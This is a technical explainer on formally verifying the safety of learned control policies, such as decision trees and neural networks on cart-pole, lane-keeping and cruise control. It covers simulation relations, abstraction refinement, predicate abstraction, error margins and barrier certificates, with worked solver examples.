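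The proof covers ten steps of the linear system, in a task where a full score takes 200. It doesn't strictly establish anything about the true cart-pole, even for those ten steps, because the formula doesn't account for the difference between As + Ba and the real next state. Bastani and colleagues say the approximation is good as long as the pole's angle is small. For example, it replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which gives an error of about 0.00002 at 0.05 radians and 0.0015 at 0.21 radians (12 degrees), where the standard benchmark counts the pole as fallen.

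But the proof is supposed to establish that the angle is small, so it can't assume this. The solution is to bound the error for every permitted angle and let the formula's next state vary by that much. Bastani and colleagues similarly suggest in their conclusion using upper and lower piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics, and an invariant set to remove the ten-step limit.

Their other cart-pole result is about stability, which here means that the system settles with the pole upright and everything at rest. Neither the first network nor its tree was stable, since full reward only required the pole not to fall. They therefore extracted a new tree from a classical controller, with a linear function of the state in each leaf instead of a fixed action. They did not use Z3 for this proof. They replaced the dynamics with a degree-5 Taylor approximation, a polynomial that matches them closely near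 the upright position, and used sum-of-squares programming, an optimization method, to find a Lyapunov function in 3.9 seconds. Their result is that every run of the polynomial system settles if all four state values start within 0.03 of zero.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this "approximates the true property but works well in practice". Because the polynomial has the same linear part as the full equations, a classical theorem of Lyapunov's guarantees that the full system also settles from all starts close enough to upright. The theorem doesn't specify how close, so the figure of 0.03 applies only to the polynomial.

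That figure also depends on how the proof treats the tree's leaves. Bastani and colleagues compute a stable region for the leaf that contains the upright position, then keep the part of the region where the tree uses that leaf. A run could start in that part and cross into the other leaf, where a different rule applies. The guarantee is secure only for a set that lies entirely within the leaf and that no run starting inside it ever exits.

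### Tree policies since 2018

Ten steps turned out to be a very short test. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to extract 21 new trees for the standard cart-pole task of balancing the pole without leaving the track. Their verifier uses the benchmark's nonlinear equations. It divides the possible states into boxes, one for each tree leaf they fall in, and then computes a new box for each that is certain to contain every next state. As with the ARCH tools, only a "safe" answer is conclusive.

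The three trees with near-maximal reward all passed the first ten steps, which supports the 2018 result without relying on its linear approximation. Over 200 steps, the verifier could not prove any of the 21 trees safe, and König and colleagues found actual failing runs for 20 of them. One of the high-reward trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts. These failures don't contradict the 2018 proof, which covered different trees on a different task.

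König and colleagues also use the violations to improve trees. They trace each violation back ten steps and retrain the tree from the states found there. For trees first trained with another method, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, at which point most runs had exhausted the computer's memory. Average reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On a task where a car has to build up speed to leave a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car always reaches the goal within 200 steps.

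Schilling, Lukina and colleagues had already proved, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023), that a five-node cart-pole tree keeps the pole balanced forever under the nonlinear differential equations. Like the 2018 stability proof, theirs uses Taylor polynomials, but it adds to each one an interval guaranteed to contain the error. It also covers the time between decisions, when a system can briefly leave the safe region and return before the next step. They could not verify a tree for the harder task that begins with the pole hanging down. They also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every tree, whether it is safe over unlimited time, even when the motion depends only on the chosen action.

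*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) extends solver verification to policies that combine several decision trees and use a linear score to choose which one acts. On cart-pole, one such policy reduces to a single test on a weighted sum of the four state variables. An ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, so it needs many tests and can still only approximate this policy. Z3 verified all the paper's cart-pole policies, but only for the same ten steps of the same kind of linear model. The checks took between 5.5 and 336 seconds, depending mainly on the number of trees.

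Z3 is no longer the fastest choice for such work. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues studied policies that add up the outputs of many decision trees in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. They verified these policies with policy predicate abstraction, in which a solver determines which groups of states can follow one another. Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, was faster than Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems. The tree policies were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the neural networks they imitated, and performed similarly. In 2026, Schubert and Höller verified more of the standard problems in less time by storing sets of states as compact decision diagrams, as described in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*. Their method requires every state variable to be a whole number within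 fixed limits.

Other work addresses the gap between the tree and the original network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm for converting a network with a finite set of actions into a tree that makes exactly the same decisions, so a proof about the tree also covers the network. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) study teams of agents that send each other messages, using trees that only approximate the agents' networks. They simulated the original networks and found that the verified safety properties carried over with a deviation of less than 0.6 percentage points. Because they measured this on sampled runs, it does not prove that the networks themselves satisfy those properties.

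## When does a proof about an abstract model carry over to the real environment?

A safety proof carries over to the real environment when the abstract model is an over-approximation, as whiRL's model of network traffic was. The ten-step cart-pole proof doesn't carry over to a real cart-pole, because its linear formula doesn't allow for any difference between the predicted next state and the true one.

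### The simulation condition

Abstract models often group states together, for example by treating all positions between 0 and 0.1 as one. Write g(s) for the group that contains the state s. If the model keeps every state separate, g(s) is just s. The model "simulates" the real closed loop if it meets three conditions:

1. If a real run can start in s, an abstract run can start in g(s).
2. If the real closed loop can go from s to s' in one step, the abstract one can go from g(s) to g(s').
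3. If s is a bad state, g(s) counts as bad.

Robin Milner introduced this sense of "simulation", which is unrelated to running a simulator, in 1971 to compare programs. In the early 1990s, Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and David Long used this kind of abstraction in model checking, the automatic verification of systems that move from state to state. One of their examples was a processor circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states.

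The proof that safety carries over is an induction along a real run s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. By the first condition, g(s₀) is a permitted start in the abstract model. Suppose the groups from g(s₀) to g(sₜ) form an abstract run. The real system moves from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, so by the second condition the abstract model can move from g(sₜ) to g(sₜ₊₁), which extends the abstract run by one step. Every real run therefore has a matching abstract run. If the solver has proved that no abstract run visits a bad group, then by the third condition no real run visits a bad state.

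A model that meets the second condition is an over-approximation. The lane model x' = x + u fails it as soon as the road or the steering adds any disturbance. Replacing the equation with a band fixes this:

```
x + u - 0.05  <=  x'  <=  x + u + 0.05
```

This is an over-approximation if the real next state is always within 0.05 of x + u. The three-leaf policy still passes, because the next state now lies between −0.55 and 0.55. The next section, on error margins, covers how wide such a band can get before a proof fails.

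A proof by inductive invariant needs the second condition to hold only for states inside the invariant and the actions the policy picks there. For example, if the cart-pole's invariant contains only small angles, the linear model widened by a suitable band has to cover only the transitions from those angles. The proof assumes that the current angle is small and concludes that the next one is small too, so the argument isn't circular.

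### The guarantee for a single run

Observation cannot confirm that a model covers every possible transition, but the induction uses only the transitions that one run actually makes, so a weaker guarantee holds without full coverage. If a real run starts in a state the model permits, and its first uncovered transition is from sₜ to sₜ₊₁, then every state from s₀ to sₜ is safe. This holds even if the model is wrong about every transition outside that part of the run. If the proof covers only ten steps, the guarantee ends after ten steps or at sₜ, whichever comes first.

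Here is a run of the three-leaf policy, compared with the band above:

| State x | Action u | Model allows | Observed next state | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.5 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.42 | Yes |
| 0.42 | −0.5 | −0.13 to −0.03 | −0.05 | Yes |
| −0.05 | 0 | −0.10 to 0.00 | 0.30 | No |

The proof guarantees that 0.90, 0.42 and −0.05 are safe, but it guarantees nothing about 0.30, which a gust of wind caused. That state happens to be safe, and because it lies in the invariant from −1 to 1, a new guarantee begins there. After a proof by unrolling, a new guarantee would begin only if 0.30 were also a permitted starting state. If the model used the exact equation x' = x + u instead of the band, the proof would not cover even the first transition, so it would guarantee only the starting state.

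The single-run form is limited in practice because an uncovered transition can be detected only after it has happened, by comparing it with the model. By then the agent may already have collided with something.

### Which properties carry over

If the simulation condition holds, a proof that no run of the model ever does something carries over to the real environment. A proof that the agent can reach the goal does not carry over, because the abstract run that reaches the goal may use a transition that doesn't exist in the real environment. For example, a model that allows every transition is a valid over-approximation, and every goal is reachable in one step in that model.

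Proving that something can happen requires an under-approximation, a model whose transitions are all possible in the real environment. Every run of such a model is a real run, so any path to the goal or counterexample found in the model also exists in the real environment. A proof of safety in an under-approximation does not carry over, because the model may lack a transition that causes a crash.

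A proof that every run eventually reaches the goal carries over from an over-approximation only if some extra conditions hold. Every infinite real run has a matching abstract run, so if all infinite abstract runs reach the goal, all infinite real runs do too. This requires that a group of states count as a goal only if all its states are goals, whereas a group counts as bad if even one of its states is bad. The real run must also keep going, because an agent that stops halfway never reaches the goal, even though the matching abstract run might continue and reach it. Over-approximation also tends to add loops that make no progress, such as an action that fails every time. Verifiers usually exclude these loops with a fairness assumption, for instance that no action fails forever, and the proof then carries over only if that assumption is true of the real environment.

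Many models in practice are neither over- nor under-approximations. For example, a vehicle might have two states, "road", where every run starts, and "ditch", which is bad. If the vehicle always stays on the road in the model but goes from road to ditch in reality, the solver proves the model safe and the real vehicle crashes. If the model goes from road to ditch but the real vehicle stays on the road, the solver finds a crash that can't happen. In both cases the model includes a transition that can't happen in reality and omits one that does, so neither answer supports a conclusion about the real vehicle.

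| Abstract model | No violation exists in the model | The solver finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The real system is safe | The violation may be spurious |
| Under-approximation | A real violation may be missing | The violation is real |
| Neither | No conclusion | No conclusion |

The linear cart-pole formula belongs in the last row, as does almost any exact equation fitted to a physical system. An engineer may reasonably find a proof in such a model encouraging if they believe the mismatch between the model and the real system is small, but the proof does not show that it is.

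### Refinement guided by spurious counterexamples

Coarser models are easier to check but produce more spurious counterexamples. In 2000, Clarke and Grumberg, with Somesh Jha, Yuan Lu and Helmut Veith, described a loop that starts coarse and adds detail only where a false alarm demands it. It is known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR:

1. Build a coarse over-approximation of a detailed model and check it.
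2. If it is safe, stop, because the detailed model is safe too.
3. Otherwise take the abstract counterexample and look for a matching run in the detailed model. If there is one, stop, because the detailed model is unsafe.
4. If there isn't, the counterexample is spurious. Work out why, split the groups that caused it, and go back to step 1.

The lane policy with the defective fourth leaf illustrates one round. That policy adds 0.5 to x when x is between 0.73 and 0.74, and every run starts with x between −0.4 and 0.4. The detailed model is x' = x + u, and the abstract model begins with only two groups of states, "safe" (x from −1 to 1) and "bad" (everything else). The starting states are all in the safe group, and the step from 0.735 to 1.235 goes from safe to bad, so the abstract model has a one-step counterexample.

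No real start matches the abstract run, because the step adds 0.5 and even the largest start, 0.4, would only reach 0.9. The refinement therefore computes the weakest precondition, which is the exact condition that must hold before the step for it to end above 1. Solving x + 0.5 > 1 gives x > 0.5, so the refinement splits the safe group at 0.5. The new group from −1 to 0.5 contains all the starts, and every step from that group stays inside it. The group above 0.5 still leads to the bad states, but no abstract run reaches that group, so the policy is safe from these starts.

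Step 3 checks the abstract counterexample against the detailed model, not the environment. If the detailed model allows a violation that never happens in the environment, the loop will report it as real. If the model leaves out behavior that does happen, refinement will not add it.

### Policy predicate abstraction

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies this idea most directly to learned agents, using a method called policy predicate abstraction. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the state, such as x ≥ y, and all states that satisfy exactly the same predicates from a fixed list form one group. Ordinary predicate abstraction, which Susanne Graf and Hassen Saïdi introduced in 1997, includes every transition that any action could cause. The policy version includes only the transitions that the policy's own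 actions can cause. It starts with the groups that contain starting states and repeatedly uses an SMT solver to find which groups can come next. If this search never reaches a group containing a bad state, the policy is safe.

Each question is about one action and one pair of groups. In an example from Vinzent and colleagues, x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the only predicate is x ≥ y. One action subtracts 1 from x and is available only when x ≥ y. The solver uses the first four lines below to check whether this action can lead from the group where x ≥ y to the group where x < y. The last two lines add a small network that scores each of three actions, with weights made up here for illustration.

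```
0 <= x, y, x' <= 5
x >= y                     first group; action available
x' = x - 1                 effect of the action
not (x' >= y)              second group
n1 = ReLU(y - x + 1),  n2 = ReLU(x - y),  n3 = 0
n2 > n1  and  n2 > n3      the network ranks this action first
```

Without the network, the query is satisfiable, for instance by x = y = 1, so ordinary predicate abstraction includes this transition. Adding the network makes the query unsatisfiable, which removes the transition from the abstraction. The first four lines force x = y, and in that case n1 is 1 and n2 is 0, so the policy would pick a different action.

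Unlike unrolling, the method needs only one copy of the network per query, but there may be thousands of queries, and Z3 is slow on each. Vinzent and colleagues therefore first let the whole-number variables take real values, so that the specialised solver Marabou can handle the query. If the relaxed query is unsatisfiable, so is the original. If Marabou returns whole numbers, the transition exists. Marabou may also return, for example, x = 1.7 and y = 1, which satisfies all six lines above although no whole numbers do. The search then tries again with x ≤ 1 and with x ≥ 2.

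The tests used four planning problems and networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Z3 alone completed only a few of the abstractions within 12 hours, and the version with Marabou and splitting did far better. In a block-stacking problem, this version proved the policies safe from every starting state once the predicates described everything except the running costs of the moves. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states safe. Unrolling got no further than 7 steps on any problem except a small racetrack. Verifying a policy sometimes took less computation than verifying the environment with all actions allowed, because a fixed policy visits far fewer states.

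In that first study, a person had to choose the predicates, and the method worked well only for a narrow range of choices. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated this step with the refinement loop. An abstract counterexample about a policy can be spurious for two reasons. First, the environment may not allow the sequence of actions from any single start, as in the lane example. Second, the environment may allow the sequence, but the policy picks a different action in some state s along the way. The abstract transition then exists only because the policy would pick the required action in another state w of the same group. In this second case, the refinement adds predicates that separate s from w. Repeated splits gradually trace where the network's decision changes.

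The loop always ends with an answer if the state variables are whole numbers within fixed limits, because there are only finitely many states to separate, but it may take a very long time. With 12 hours for each of 27 policies, the best version proved 14 safe, found real violations in 6, and left 7 undecided. The proofs took from 9 seconds to 11.7 hours. nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, found violations in the same 6 policies, some of them much faster, but did not prove any policy safe.

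Two of the 14 proofs are about policies for the sliding-tile puzzle. Jain and colleagues, who later extended the method to ensembles of decision trees, left that puzzle out of their tests because its neural policies never reach the goal. The safety proofs are still correct, because a policy satisfies the specification if it never enters a forbidden arrangement, even if it moves tiles forever without solving the puzzle.

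Jain and colleagues also applied the method to a real-valued state space, for Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that measures distances with laser sensors. Those measurements change nonlinearly as the robot turns, so the model allows a range of outcomes for each action instead of computing the new readings exactly. Earlier work had only checked whether the robot would drive into a wall directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues checked whether it would do so from several steps away, and for one neural policy the verification time stayed the same as the distance grew. The over-approximation can't serve as a simulator because it allows many next states, so they trained the tree policies on a million randomly generated states instead of on recorded runs. They call it a coincidence that the trees that copied an unsafe network were safe. At the last step, these trees turn where the network drives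 into the wall.

The latest extension, presented in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), verifies that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most some limit, however the choices left open by the model are resolved. A counterexample is now a set of abstract paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Such a set can also be spurious because its paths require different starting states. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and two abstract paths to a bad state each have probability 0.3, but no starting state allows both. Their probabilities add up to 0.6, but no actual start has a failure probability above 0.3, so the refinement must separate the starts. In the paper's experiments, the method produced useful bounds, while existing probabilistic model checkers solved almost none of the problems.

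All these studies take the planning model as given. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), one of the method's main limitations is that it needs a formal model of the decision problem and access to the network's weights.

### From simulator code to a formula

Many agents train in a simulator, whose code already determines every transition. Symbolic execution, which James King described in 1976, can turn that code into a formula. It runs the program with symbols in place of numbers, and at each "if" it follows both branches and records the condition for each. In a game like toy Pong, the lines that bounce a ball off the top of a screen 20 units high might be

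```
y = y + vy
if y > 20:
    vy = -vy
```

If y and vy start as the symbols Y and V, one branch gives "Y + V > 20, y' = Y + V, vy' = −V" and the other gives "Y + V ≤ 20, y' = Y + V, vy' = V". Joining the two with "or" gives the transition formula for these lines. A call to a random number generator becomes an unknown that can take any value in the generator's range.

A verification result covers the code only if the tool has followed every branch. Loops without a fixed limit and calls to compiled libraries often make this impossible. The tool can then replace the value that the difficult part returns with an unknown, restricted only by bounds that certainly hold, which gives an over-approximation. Bug-finding tools often use the value returned in one actual run instead. This gives an under-approximation, so the bugs they find are real, but finding none does not prove that the code has none.

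Rounding is a smaller problem. In the usual 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. A formula over the real numbers allows only 0.3, so the model does not strictly cover the simulator's own transition. One can either use the solver's floating-point arithmetic, which is slower, or add a tiny tolerance to each equation.

### Sound models of continuous dynamics

For continuous motion, the shape of the groups matters as much as their size. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) verify a neural cruise control that keeps a car behind another one. They compute a set that contains every state the two cars can reach, stopping when it no longer grows. Rectangles, which bound each variable separately, caused a false alarm. Suppose the rear car is between 80 and 120 meters along the road and the front car is always exactly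 20 meters ahead, so between 100 and 140. A rectangle keeps only the two ranges, so it includes the rear car at 120 and the front car at 100, which is a crash. Octagons avoid this crash because they also bound differences between variables, but they still track absolute positions, which increase forever, so the set never stopped growing. A shape that tracks the distance between the cars but ignores their absolute positions gave a proof for unlimited time.

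Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that a network computes from the state. Their abstraction, an interval Markov decision process, groups states together. States in the same group can have quite different action probabilities, so the abstraction gives each transition a range of probabilities. For each group and action, it over-approximates the possible next states by a group that contains them all, and the policy by lower and upper bounds on the probability of choosing that action. Bacci and Parker prove that the largest failure probability in the abstraction, over a fixed number of steps, is at least as large as the true one.

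Suppose that the policy brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97, depending on where in the group the state is. Braking keeps the car in the same group, and not braking causes an immediate crash. The upper bound on the risk over three steps is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, but a car that always stays in states where the policy brakes with probability 0.97 has a true risk of about 9 percent. The bound is valid but loose, and splitting the group tightens it. Using the smallest probabilities instead doesn't give a valid lower bound on the risk, because the calculation still assumes the worst position within each group and counts a whole group as failed if any state in it is a failure.

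*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) uses a neural network as the environment model rather than as the policy. The method starts with a differential equation in which a function f gives the rate of change in each state, and trains a small ReLU network N to imitate f at sample points. dReal then searches the whole region of interest for a state where N and f differ by more than a chosen bound ε. If it finds one, the method adds that state to the training samples and retrains N. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", the bound holds everywhere in the region.

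A simple case is f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, with the network N(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5). The two agree at 0, 0.5 and 1. For an error bound of ε = 0.05, the solver can return the counterexample x = 0.25, where f is 0.0625 and N is 0.125. For ε = 0.0625 no counterexample exists, because N and f never differ by more than that.

The abstract model is then "the rate of change is N(x) + d", where d can be anything of size at most ε at every moment. Every trajectory of the original equation is also a trajectory of this model, because the solver has proved that the actual rate of change differs from N(x) by at most ε, and d can equal that difference. If the original equation already includes a disturbance, ε has to cover that as well. The new model is easier to verify because each combination of active and inactive neurons in N gives a linear equation. The guarantee applies only while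 the state stays in the region that the solver checked, so a safety proof should treat leaving that region as a violation.

Abate and colleagues tested neural abstraction on six systems and verified all of them. Flow*, an established tool for nonlinear equations, verified two of the six. It took 1.3 and 62 seconds, while neural abstraction took 215 and 219 seconds on the same two. Flow* failed on the other four, which include equations whose slope becomes infinite at some point. The networks had at most 28 neurons and the systems had few variables. The solver's check of ε took the most time, and that time grows quickly with the number of neurons and variables.

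### Where the chain ends

Each of these methods proves that one description covers another. Symbolic execution covers the simulator's code, policy predicate abstraction covers a planning model, and dReal's bound relates the network N to the function f. None of them compares f with a measurement. A mistake in the simulator, such as a missing friction term, therefore carries through every later step without invalidating the final proof. Marzari and colleagues list as an open question whether a guarantee should be about the policy, the closed loop, or a whole set of possible environments.

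One can also build the abstraction directly from recorded runs, but the result then depends on how complete the recordings are (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025, *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*).

The cruise-control proof covers unlimited time, but only in a model where the front car travels at a constant 28 meters per second. Bacci and colleagues describe such a result as showing that an agent is safe "w.r.t. a model". When a real driver in front brakes, the model doesn't include that transition, so the guarantee holds only up to the state just before it. A model in which the front car may slow down by up to 8 meters per second every second would cover most braking. If the policy passed that harder check, the guarantee would then depend on the front car never slowing down faster than that, for example by hitting something.

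## How large an error in the dynamics can a proof tolerate?

The band of 0.05 around the lane model's prediction allowed for some model error, the distance between the predicted and actual next states. The error margin is the largest model error for which a given proof still holds. To find it, one can add an unknown error d to the predicted next state and have the solver search for a d within a chosen limit that leads to a violation.

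### The margin of the lane policy

For the three-leaf policy, this takes two new lines, followed by a replacement for the line that held the abstract model:

```
(declare-const d Real)
(assert (and (<= (- 0.5) d) (<= d 0.5)))
(assert (= y (+ x u d)))
```

Without any error, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An error of up to 0.5 can't take it out of the range from −1 to 1, so the query is unsatisfiable. With a limit of 0.51, the solver can pick x = 1 and d = 0.51, which gives x' = 1.01. The error margin is therefore exactly 0.5. The error can differ from step to step, because the one-step query covers each step separately.

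For a larger policy, one can find the margin by bisection, because raising the limit only adds transitions, so a proof for one limit also holds for every smaller one. Starting from a range of 0 to 1, ten queries locate the margin to within 0.001. If a query times out, counting it as a failure makes the result a lower bound on the margin.

The margin depends on the invariant used in the proof, so two proofs about the same policy can have different margins. The earlier proof for the policy with the defective leaf between 0.73 and 0.74 used the set of starting states, from −0.4 to 0.4, as its invariant. Its margin is zero, because the policy does nothing at x = 0.4 and any outward error there takes the vehicle out of the set. The range from −0.7 to 0.7 is also an invariant, and its margin is 0.3. No invariant for this policy can have a much larger margin, because an error slightly above 0.33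 can move the vehicle from 0.4 straight into the defective leaf. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a disturbance to a continuous-time system likewise breaks the original invariant but leaves a somewhat larger set invariant.

For some safe systems, no proof can tolerate any error in the dynamics. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) notes that a safe system can become unsafe under every perturbation, however small. For example, under a lane policy that never acts, a vehicle that starts at 0.4 in the model x' = x + u stays there. With an outward error of 0.001 per step, it leaves the safe range after 601 steps.

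### A wrong actuator strength

The engineer often knows something about where the error comes from. Suppose the steering is stronger or weaker than in the model, so that the real next state is x + gu for some unknown strength g. The model has g = 1, so its error is (g − 1)u. Since |u| is at most 0.5, this error stays within the margin of 0.5 if g is between 0 and 2.

A direct query that makes g an unknown in the formula and uses x' = x + gu gives a better answer. When x is above 0.4, the next state is x − 0.5g. From x = 1, the next state must not exceed 1, so g must be at least 0. From just above 0.4, it must not fall below −1, so g can be at most 2.8. The leaf for x below −0.4 gives the same bounds by symmetry, and the middle leaf doesn't use the actuator. The policy is therefore safe for any g from 0 to 2.8.

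At g = 2.8, the model error is 0.9, far more than the additive margin. An additive limit of 0.9 would allow a next state of 1.4 from x = 1. An actuator that is too strong can't cause that error, because it always errs in the direction of the action, and from x = 1 it moves the vehicle to −0.4. Control engineers call modeling an error by its cause structured uncertainty. It gives stronger results because it rules out errors that the assumed cause can't produce, but the proof then covers only that cause. A formula can also include both unknowns. If the next state is x + gu + d, with d between −0.1 and 0.1 for wind, the policy is safe for g from 0.2 to 2.6.

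In a tree with a fixed action in each leaf, gu is linear, but in the two-neuron ReLU policy, u depends on x, so gu multiplies two unknowns and the formula is much harder to solve. We can avoid this product with two linear queries, one at each end of the range of g. For any fixed x, the next state moves along a straight line as g changes, and the safe range is a single interval, so if the next state is safe at both ends, it is also safe everywhere between them. This policy tolerates any g from 0 to about 3.3.

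An unrolled proof also depends on whether g can change during a run. If all the steps share one unknown g, the proof covers an actuator whose strength is unknown but constant. Giving each step its own unknown g also covers an actuator whose strength varies, but makes the proof harder. The one-step invariant query always covers the varying case.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use this kind of uncertainty for a neural controller that balances a pendulum. They add an extra torque of 0.25wu to the commanded torque u, where w is an unknown between −1 and 1. The real torque can therefore be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25 times the commanded torque, and this ratio can be constant or vary over time. They use bisection to find the largest region of states that α,β-CROWN can certify. An older method,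 which replaces the pendulum's nonlinear terms with quadratic bounds, certified an area of 0.80 (in units of angle times angular velocity). α,β-CROWN certified 6.0 for the same controller, and 8.1 after they trained the controller and its certificate together.

### How error builds up along a run

Some proofs, such as the ten-step cart-pole proof by Bastani and colleagues, have no error term in the formula. One can still bound how far a real run can stray from the model's run, then check that the model's run stays at least that far from every bad state.

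Let f(s) be the real next state after s, and m(s) the model's, both with the policy included. Two assumptions are needed. The first is that f(s) and m(s) are never more than e apart. The second is that m has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that one step of the model makes the distance between two states at most L times as large. If the real run is in state s and the model's run is in state z, the gap after the next step is

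```
|f(s) - m(z)|  <=  |f(s) - m(s)| + |m(s) - m(z)|
               <=  e + L |s - z|
```

Both runs start in the same state, so the gap is at most e after one step and e + Le after two. After T steps it is at most

```
e (1 + L + L^2 + ... + L^(T-1))  =  e (L^T - 1) / (L - 1)
```

or simply eT if L is 1. For e = 0.01, the bounds are:

| L | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
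| 0.5 | 0.019 | just under 0.02 | just under 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.074 | 1.87 | 455 |

With L = 0.5, each step halves the existing gap before adding the new error, so the gap never reaches 0.02. With L = 1.2, the bound after 20 steps is nearly as wide as the lane, so it is useless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this growth as the reason many practical methods use a learned model to predict only a few steps ahead.

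Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for environments with random transitions. They measure the gap between two probability distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They also show that L can be the Lipschitz constant of either the model or the real environment, whichever is smaller. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so no formula that uses only e, L and T can improve on it.

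Their theorem assumes that both runs use the same fixed sequence of actions. A policy reacts to the state, so after the first error it may choose different actions in the two runs, and L must describe the policy and the environment together. Calculating L from separate constants for the policy and the environment may give a very pessimistic result. In the lane example, the model x + u changes by at most 1 per unit of x and 1 per unit of u, and the ReLU policy's output changes by at most 1 per unit of x. Combining these constants gives L = 2, which bounds the gap after 20 steps at 10,486. But the policy steers against the offset, so the true constant of the closed loop is 1, and the gap is at most 0.2.

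### Policies that jump between actions

A decision tree has no finite L. If the model's state is 0.400 and the real state is 0.401, the three-leaf policy does nothing in the model and subtracts 0.5 in reality. The gap grows from 0.001 to 0.499 in one step, and a smaller initial gap would grow by an even larger factor.

In the recorded run from the previous section, the real vehicle went from 0.90 to 0.42 and then to −0.05, and the model's one-step predictions were off by only 0.02 and 0.03. The model's own run goes from 0.90 to 0.40 and stays there because 0.40 isn't above the threshold, so after two steps the runs are 0.45 apart.

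The comparison works as long as both runs stay on the same side of every threshold. One can check this using the distance from a state to the nearest change of action, which Bastani and colleagues computed for the Atari Pong tree. If the gap between the runs is smaller than that distance at every step, both runs choose the same actions, and L only has to describe the environment. For example, a model run that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.3 and stays there, 0.1 from the threshold. With errors of at most 0.01 per step, the comparison is valid for at least ten steps. After that, the real vehicle may have drifted across the threshold.

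The invariant proof avoids this problem because it doesn't compare two runs. The policy reads the real state, and the query covers every leaf, so it doesn't matter which side of the threshold the state is on. The proof for the tree therefore tolerates errors of up to 0.5 per step, while the comparison can fail after an error of 0.001.

### Approximate simulation

Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, call exact simulation "restrictive and not robust" for systems that interact with the physical world. They replace it with a relation that tolerates a fixed distance r. The relation consists of pairs of a real state and a model state, and every pair must meet two conditions:

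1. The two states are at most r apart.
2. For every step that the real system can take, the model has a step that leads to another pair in the relation.

If every real starting state also has a partner among the model's starting states, every real run has a model run that stays within r of it forever. The proof is the same induction as for exact simulation, which is the case r = 0. Girard, Julius and Pappas explain in *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (2007) that the real system is then safe if the model never comes within r of a bad state.

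When L is below 1, the error bound from the previous calculation gives such a relation. Let r = e/(1 − L), and relate every pair of states that are at most r apart. After one step, their distance is at most e + Lr = r, so the new states are also related. For e = 0.01 and L = 0.5, r is 0.02.

Girard and Pappas also prove that distances add up along a chain of models. If a simulator stays within 0.02 of the real system, and a simplified formula stays within 0.03 of the simulator, the formula stays within 0.05 of the real system. An engineer can therefore check each simplification separately.

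Systems that switch between several rules of motion need an extra condition. Whenever the real system can switch, the model must be able to switch from every state paired with the real one. For a tree policy, this means the model can use either of two neighboring leaves near the threshold between them. In the recorded run, the model could then subtract 0.5 at 0.40 and move to −0.10, close to the real −0.05. This fixes the jump, but small errors still add up in the lane example. The real vehicle can drift from 0 to beyond 0.4 while the model's vehicle stays at 0, so no r below 0.4 works unless the model also has an error term.

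To find a relation for continuous motion, Girard and colleagues look for a simulation function. This is a function of the model's state and the real system's state that is never smaller than the distance between them. For every real disturbance, some step of the model must keep the function from increasing. They compare it with a robust control Lyapunov function, which has to satisfy a stronger condition because a single control action must work for every disturbance.

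### Lyapunov and barrier conditions with a bounded error

An invariant often takes the form of a barrier certificate, which Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). This is a function B of the state that is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every bad state, and no run can go from a state where B ≤ 0 to one where B > 0. For the lane policy, B(x) = x² − 1 works. In the robust version, the condition on steps must hold for every permitted error, which for this policy means any d between −0.5 and 0.5. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) extends the robust version to several steps at a time, in the manner of k-induction. According to the paper, such a certificate exists exactly when the system is safe under every permitted input, so the difficulty is finding one. In *LLM2Cert* (2026),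 language models propose certificates, and SMT solvers and the proof checker Lean test them. The solvers and Lean each settled some conditions that the other could not.

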